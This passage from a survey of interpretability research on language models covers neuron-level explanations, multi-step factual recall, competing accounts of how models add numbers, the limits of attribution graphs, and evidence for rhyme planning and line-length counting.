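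Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model distinguished passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though this test is easy for a neuron about a topic such as Colorado. A stricter test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult to do with a wrong description.

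Later the same month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about password cracking and on text about the Gospels, so by the usual standard it is polysemantic. But in both cases the vector it writes to the stream promotes "John", once for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

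Their work also bears on the Space Needle example. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the fact isn't stored in a single place. Yet those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, and researchers can interpret them. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it. This is what one would expect if a method can change a model's answer without erasing the fact.

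### How many neurons it takes

The sparsity figure in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many of the most active neurons it had to keep on every token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
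|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed for each token still rises about twentyfold, to roughly 286,000. Nobody can read that many neuron descriptions to understand one token, however clear each description is.

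The study also found that Goodfire's model looked sparser because Tigges and colleagues left out the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model or tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

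Bushnaq's warning about loss also applies here, since even a 2.9% rise could correspond to a noticeable drop in ability. The activations that the cut removed may matter for the unusual prompts that most need explaining. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

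Researchers may disagree about superposition less than their papers' titles suggest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream (the numbers passed between layers) but not among the neurons, partly because the stream has to compress far more. GPT-3, for example, has 384 neurons for every entry in its residual stream. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If Linsefors is right, the neurons could be fairly free of superposition, but researchers who study the stream would still need something like a sparse autoencoder.

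### Recalling one fact to find another

Some questions combine two facts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned to go directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". Researchers can tell which happened only by looking inside the network.

Arora and colleagues examined 50 such questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the question about Dallas, their method found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the output. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Other researchers had already found the same groups in a different model, using transcoder features.

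They then scaled each group's activations and checked the model's top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a direct link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect another state's capital. Scaling any group except "state" changed the top prediction in a way that fit the group's label. On most of the 50 questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

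The diagram of six groups simplifies the computation it represents, leaving out more than nine-tenths of the influential neurons. People selected the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and picked the factor for each group from a range between −4 and 4. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Yavuz recounts a similar example from Goodfire's essay, a riddle about *The Lion King*. To answer it, the model must identify the film's hero, Simba, and then the character who killed Simba's father, Scar. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar". The researchers used an attribution graph to identify a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When they removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability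 of "Scar" was 0.91.

These 18 neurons clearly matter, since removing neurons at random had no similar effect. They may hold the model's knowledge of who killed whom, so that without them it gets stuck after the first step. But any serious damage to a two-step computation might also make the model answer with the intermediate result, "Simba". Yavuz found that small models typically give the intermediate result when they fail such questions without any interference, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set.

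### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons in such a group are necessary, whether other neurons would work as well, and whether the group carries any information specific to the question. A group of twelve neurons has 4,096 (2^12) subsets, few enough to test them all. Qwen3-32B was too big for the available hardware, so the experiments used models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

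In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve influential neurons. Setting them to zero cut the right option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and on ten new ones. By the usual standards, these results would show that Yavuz had found the neurons that recall capitals.

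Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with the ones they had on other capital questions, which had almost no effect. The activations typically differed by only 0.12 between questions, on a base of about 2.5, so a neuron had nearly the same value for France as for Sweden. The model depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried any information about Paris. One of them was the most influential neuron for all ten questions, and remained so when Yavuz swapped the two options. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because it only shows that the chosen neurons matter more than most.

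The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) could answer nearly all the single steps but only about half of the 20 combined questions. On the combined questions each model got right, Yavuz patched twelve neurons with their activations from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This put the intermediate answer ahead of the right one on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma, while patching twelve random neurons never did.

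Patching these neurons erased the right answer's lead on the combined questions they had been chosen for, and gave the intermediate answer a lead about half to nine-tenths as large. On a different question, patching the same neurons with activations from that question's own first step removed only 9–18% of the lead, so their effect depended on the question. When Yavuz instead inserted activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba, the right answer still lost most of its lead, which shows that part of the effect was plain disruption. The twelve neurons therefore can't be described simply as the place where the model keeps the intermediate answer.

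Changing the answer rarely required all twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer for 3 of the 10 questions that the full group could flip in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. In those cases, it makes no sense to say that the step happens in one particular subset.

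Separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Many different changes will reverse a small lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the two groups involved different questions, so the pattern needs to be tested again on new cases. The counts also depend on how the twelve neurons were selected, since the search could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

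As Yavuz says, none of this refutes Goodfire's result. The 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B may well carry knowledge about *The Lion King*. Researchers could test this by replacing the neurons' activations with those from other two-step riddles. If the model still answered "Scar", the neurons would probably be supplying something it needs for any such riddle. If the answer changed, researchers would still have to distinguish the loss of that knowledge from the disruption that Yavuz saw in the smaller models.

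## Competing accounts of how a model adds two numbers

Researchers can study addition more thoroughly than factual recall because they can run every case. Two numbers from 0 to 99 make only 10,000 possible pairs, few enough to plot when each neuron or feature is active. A model might memorise all 10,000 answers, or it might add digit by digit and carry, as children learn to do. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three research groups looked inside language models and found neither method, but each described its findings differently.

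The most detailed account of a single sum comes from Anthropic's researchers, who used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the prompt "36+59=" with "95". Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph in six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all the model's MLP layers together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.
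2. Run the model on the prompt and record the gap between each MLP layer's real output and the imitation. Add these gaps back as error terms, which influence later features but have no explanation of their own.
3. Hold the attention patterns (the weights that heads give to each position) and the normalisation at their recorded values.
4. Calculate how strongly each feature influences each later one.
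5. Prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the result by changing their activations in the original model.

Because of step 3, the calculation in step 4 is simple addition:

input to feature t = a(1)·w(1→t) + a(2)·w(2→t) + …

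where a(s) is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w(s→t) is a number that stays constant for this prompt. The error terms and the prompt's own tokens contribute in the same way. Each contributor has its own list of contributors, so researchers can follow the influence back to the prompt.

The graph reproduces the model's logits exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Like Gao and Gao's list, it would still add up to the right total however bad the features were. Without error terms, the largest transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model gave the same top token as the model on only half of the test prompts, a set that left out the easiest predictions. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and the evidence for it has to come from the interventions in step 6.

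### One path for the size, another for the last digit

In Haiku's graph for 36+59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for adding two such numbers, which feeds another for sums near 92. A second path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which feeds one for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. The paths combine near the end of the network, and 95 is consistent with all three.

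Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to pick the right one. This procedure therefore doesn't need to carry a 1, although Haiku describes carrying when asked how it got the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "6 + 9" lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. They also show why the network needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold, which we can set at zero. Suppose a feature received separate signals from the two numbers and tried to detect every pair that sums to 5. Its totals would satisfy

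total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four signals. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. No single feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, but lookup features for particular pairs can feed one that does.

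To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its original value. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest. These results are evidence for two largely separate paths, but they don't show that anyone can predict what the model will answer when one path is disrupted.

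A journal citation provided a better test of the "6 + 9" feature. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the feature active in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36), the year the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as the label implies. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6. Because the feature does the same job in a sum, a citation and a table, it is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports related reuse in Llama, which uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle.

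### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found similar rules in individual neurons. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer.

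Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and others respond to even numbers or to particular remainders. Many of them raise the logits of all the answers that fit their pattern. Suppose the model is adding 36 and 59, and one neuron adds 3 to the logit of every number from 90 to 99 while another adds 3 to every number ending in 5. Only 95 gets both increases, which put it at least 3 nats above every other number, or odds of about 20 to 1, although neither neuron has computed the sum. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

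In Llama3-8B, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when the researchers replaced everything outside it with averages. This figure is based on the correct answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, not on the percentage of sums the circuit got right. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough for high faithfulness. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required at least 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron and those that fit the rule.

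The researchers then removed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit that type's rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other sums. This partial drop fits the account, because no single rule should be essential if several others support the same answer. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a given sum reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

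The account explains mistakes less well. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail on sums that too few rules covered. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower for the sums it got wrong, but no one could predict which sums will fail from a list of the rules that apply. The researchers also acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, so the model may divide up the task differently.

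### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right. In all three, the residual stream at a number's position roughly follows a helix, a line combined with circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ]

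with one pair of cosine and sine terms for each T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of constants that places these nine values in the stream. On the circle with T = 10, a number's angle depends only on its last digit, while the line tracks its size.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use a "Clock" algorithm, which adds numbers by adding their angles on a circle. Take 36 + 59. On the circle with period T = 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of every number ending in 5. With T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum, 342 degrees, is the position of 95.

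To test the representation, they ran a model on a sum with a different first number, then replaced the stream at that number's position with the helix for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the original answer's logit by up to 7.21. Inserting the recorded stream instead raised it by up to 8.34, so the helix recovered about 86% of the effect. The comparable figures were 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result doesn't come merely from the helix being flexible enough to fit anything. But the statistical summary did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the models probably use more than the helix to represent numbers.

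In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into logits. The model still completed 80% of the prompts when the researchers kept 1% of its neurons and set the rest to their averages. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with formulas made of the same waves as the helices preserved about 75% of the performance with the real inputs.

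What nobody has observed is the rotation. Adding two angles requires something like

cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b)

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model does this multiplication. They show that helices for the two numbers go in and a helix for the sum comes out, but the step that would make it a clock is an inference. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they accept that the Clock might be one of several methods working together.

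### The clock and the pizza

Small networks show why that inference is risky. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around to 0 at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found that some networks solve this task by adding angles, but the paper found that others trained on the same task use a different method, which it calls the Pizza algorithm.

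A Pizza network averages the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1, so both fall on the same line through the centre. Every pair that sums to 2 on the clock lands on that line, and each of the other sums has its own line, so the network can read off the answer without multiplying. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 0 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre, unless the network also uses circles with other spacings.

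Both kinds of network place numbers on circles and give the right answers, so finding the circles doesn't show which procedure a network uses. The procedure a network learned changed sharply with its width and the strength of its attention, and many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one. In both, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that a number can be identified from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. So whether the networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of an algorithm has to be.

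How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how it adds them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When an answer took several tokens, the model had to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and it developed circular representations. Several strategies worked when the whole answer was one token, and the representation then depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training.

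### Do the three accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement arises because Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix describes how the model represents the numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues' rules describe what individual neurons do with them. For example, a neuron that reads the circle with T = 10 will respond to numbers with certain last digits, so it is a wave in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account and a rule of thumb in Nikankin and colleagues'. Differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement, because both papers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

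Haiku's lookup features fit this reading too. Ameisen and colleagues found their features broadly consistent with both earlier accounts. Some resembled the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark had fitted with waves, but others, such as features for numbers that start with 95, did not. The lookup features may also be partly a product of the method. In a joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors warn that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate features, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. Haiku could therefore have a helix that the graph shows as separate entries in a lookup table. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 36 and 59 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

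Researchers still disagree about whether the model has one procedure for all pairs of numbers or many that each cover a few. Rotating 36 by one digit on the T = 10 circle would not settle this. The answer's last digit should go up by one in either case, because a lookup feature could read its input from the same circle. A better experiment would use GPT-J and compare different pairs of digits whose sums end in the same digit, such as 6+9 and 7+8. If removing the neurons most active for 6+9 ruined those sums but spared 7+8, that would favour a lookup table, while even damage across all pairs would favour a shared rotation. The experiment would have to allow for self-repair, and a mixed result is quite likely, given that the wave formulas left about a quarter of the neurons' performance unexplained. Researchers could also check whether the sums lost in that quarter depend on rules that don't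 fit the waves.

The evidence so far best supports a modest claim shared by all three studies, that these models combine partial information about an answer's size and its remainders. The case for a literal clock is weaker because its central step is missing.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Addition is a favourable case for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, an experienced researcher usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, but the experiments to check it take additional time.

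Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone. For example, they thought the "6 + 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. They corrected these mistakes only by using plots of all 10,000 sums. No such complete plot exists for a feature that responds to, say, harmful requests.

Error terms sometimes hide the whole computation. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, the graph at the scrambled words consisted of nearly all error terms, so they could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because a feature was switched off. The graph's predictions also get worse over the layers after an intervention. One layer later, the changes in the replacement model and the real model pointed in similar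 directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies then grew. The published tests are less strict than this comparison because they usually change several features at once and use whichever layers give the largest effect.

Holding attention fixed causes the most serious omission. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why a head attended there, which induction heads explain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods did better on this example. The omission matters less for 36+59, where attention mostly brings the numbers together and the MLP layers do the arithmetic.

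### Repairs and replications

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions comes from multiplying information at one by information at the other. If features make up the stream at both positions, the score splits into pairs:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of f(i) × g(j) × m(i, j)

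where f(i) is a feature's strength at the current position, g(j) is a feature's strength at the earlier one, and m(i, j) is how well the head matches the two. In the "Sally" example, the important heads looked for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what the heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

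The method also showed that checking a sum can work differently from computing one. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. Features for numbers five apart interacted with the "5" or the "6", and some attention heads attended more when the two agreed, others when they disagreed. The same heads helped the model judge whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23.

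This repair has drawbacks. It replaces the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so influence through the MLP layers no longer simply adds up. It explains a position's score, but not automatically why that position scored higher than the others. In a multiple-choice example, error terms still obscured where the model's judgement of the correct answer came from.

Other groups have reproduced many of the original findings in small open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's joint report describes separate implementations of the method and more than 7,000 graphs made on the public website Neuronpedia. It also notes that error terms often still block the important circuits. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found interesting structure in how GPT-2 compares two numbers, but also found hints that sparse replacement models may break a mechanism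 down differently.

Later work has reduced some of the labour and error. *ADAG* (2026) extends Arora and colleagues' neuron-based method, which needs no transcoder, by grouping and describing the neurons automatically. It still doesn't trace influence that works by changing where the model attends. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Across ten graphs, about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions then accounted for 90% of the influence carried by attention. This makes the retrained model easier to explain, but not necessarily the original.

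By 2026, Neuronpedia offered a public tool that includes attention in its graphs. However, *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, still holds attention fixed and leaves explaining it to future work.

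## Rhymes and line breaks that are prepared in advance

An attribution graph is traced backwards from one output token, but some tokens depend on a choice the network made many tokens earlier. Rhyme is convenient for studying this because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the end of the line before it.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet, then wrote a line that led to it. They gave the model the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

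### A rhyme chosen before its line

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" at the end of the first line activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then activated others that made the word more likely at the end of the second line.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and had the model write the line again. The line now ended in "habit" much more often. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the new lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains a comparison. A second graph, for the word "like", suggests that the comparison disappeared because the "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a".

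The researchers could also replace the plan. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, trying each token position in turn. This affected the final word only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time, and the rest of the line usually fitted. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when they added "green" and described "a lone white rabbit" when they added "rabbit". One "rabbit" line they listed as a success ended in "timid hare", so the feature probably represents some of the word's meaning too.

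The suppression results are better evidence of planning than the replacement results, because an added feature might control the ending even in a model that never plans, just as ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that didn't supply it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

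### The search for plans in other models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word. A model that completes "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin" may represent "Austin" as early as "Texas", but that would not be backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

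The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler example of preparing for a later word. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must consider the noun when it chooses the article. Of the five Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a". Setting the features for words such as "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed made "an" much more likely.

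On couplets, the same models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward, that is, of choosing earlier words to lead up to the planned rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final word of the second. But the new second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did.

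Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme and over lines with another, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single token. After a line ending in "wing", one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the last word from second lines and asked the models to complete them without seeing the first line. All the models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words before the rhyme must have helped to predict it.

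Much of the disagreement is about where and when the preparation happens. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, point out that steering in most open models works at the last word of the first line, not at the newline. If a model looks back at that word for the rhyme only late in the second line, changing the word's activations will change the ending even though the model prepared nothing. The model might still plan a few words ahead rather than a whole line, in which case the words just before the rhyme could help to predict it. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, sometimes found a feature for "night" active before the model wrote "in the night".

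Ma and Rui compared what a model represents at the newline with what it uses. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations there. In the largest model of each of three families, probes predicted the rhyme clearly better from the newline than from the first word of the new line. They then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme.

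| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other 11 models, patching at the newline had this effect at most 7% of the time. So a probe can detect the rhyme at the newline even in models that barely use it there. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the information from the rhyme word to the newline. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed all five. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and nobody knows why this model differs from the others.

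Small models have given mostly negative results. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the rhyming task and switches between planning and improvising on programming problems. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to repeat the newline experiment on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a rhyme word worked only at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme. When the model had a whole line to write, adding the feature at the newline usually put that word at the start of the line and did not change the rhyme. Even replacing the whole residual stream at the newline, in every layer, with that of another poem produced the other poem's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

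Jacopin does not treat this as refuting the Haiku result, because the models were far smaller and the features came from a different search. The evidence that the rhyme is chosen at the newline is good for Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, but it doesn't support a general claim about language models.

### Counting characters on a curve

Old emails, scanned articles and source code often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on them learns to predict the line breaks. This is harder than it seems, because the model receives tokens without their character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

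Their main example has lines of at most 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" and is 42 characters long, which leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a newline, which it does with a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model therefore needs the current count, the line width and the length of a word it has not yet written.

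To see how the model represents the count, the researchers averaged its activations at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, while a separate dimension for each count would use up too much of the residual stream. A curve that bends through a few dimensions avoids both problems and still keeps neighbouring counts apart.

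The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve at the newline tokens. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other. A flat circle shows the principle:

match = cos(angle of width − angle of count − shift)

Suppose each character adds 2 degrees, so a width of 50 is at 100 degrees and a count of 42 is at 84. A head with a shift of 16 degrees then gives a match of cos(0), or 1, so it attends most strongly to the newline when 8 characters remain. At a count of 20, the match is cos(44°), or 0.72. The real curve has extra bends, which make the peak narrower. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, a head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing as the line got longer instead of peaking near the limit.

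Haiku uses several boundary heads with different shifts, because a single head's output is similar with 5 characters remaining and with 17. Together, the heads distinguish all the distances that matter. Later layers represent the characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, a boundary based on these averages ranks them correctly 91% of the time.

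### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found the character count represented by a family of ten features. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so at about 42 characters the second was active only if its range is read loosely. The features' strengths mattered more than whether they were on. If at most two neighbouring features are active at once, ten on-off features allow only 19 combinations, far too few to distinguish 150 counts. The features' exact strengths can be used to recover the position on the curve quite well.

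The list of features is therefore accurate but unnecessarily complicated. An attribution graph shows a boundary head as many separate interactions between count features and width features, when the head is performing a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding the longer description a "complexity tax". The addition circuit has the same problem, since what looks like a lookup table there might really be a helix.

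The features were still useful for finding the curve. The team had made little progress with probes and patching alone, partly because they didn't know the model represents the count and the width separately. The geometric description also depends on knowing which quantity to measure, which is easy for characters in a line but much harder for most concepts.

Several interventions support the account. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the average activations for 42 characters with those for another count changed whether the model broke the line, as did changing the estimate of the characters remaining.

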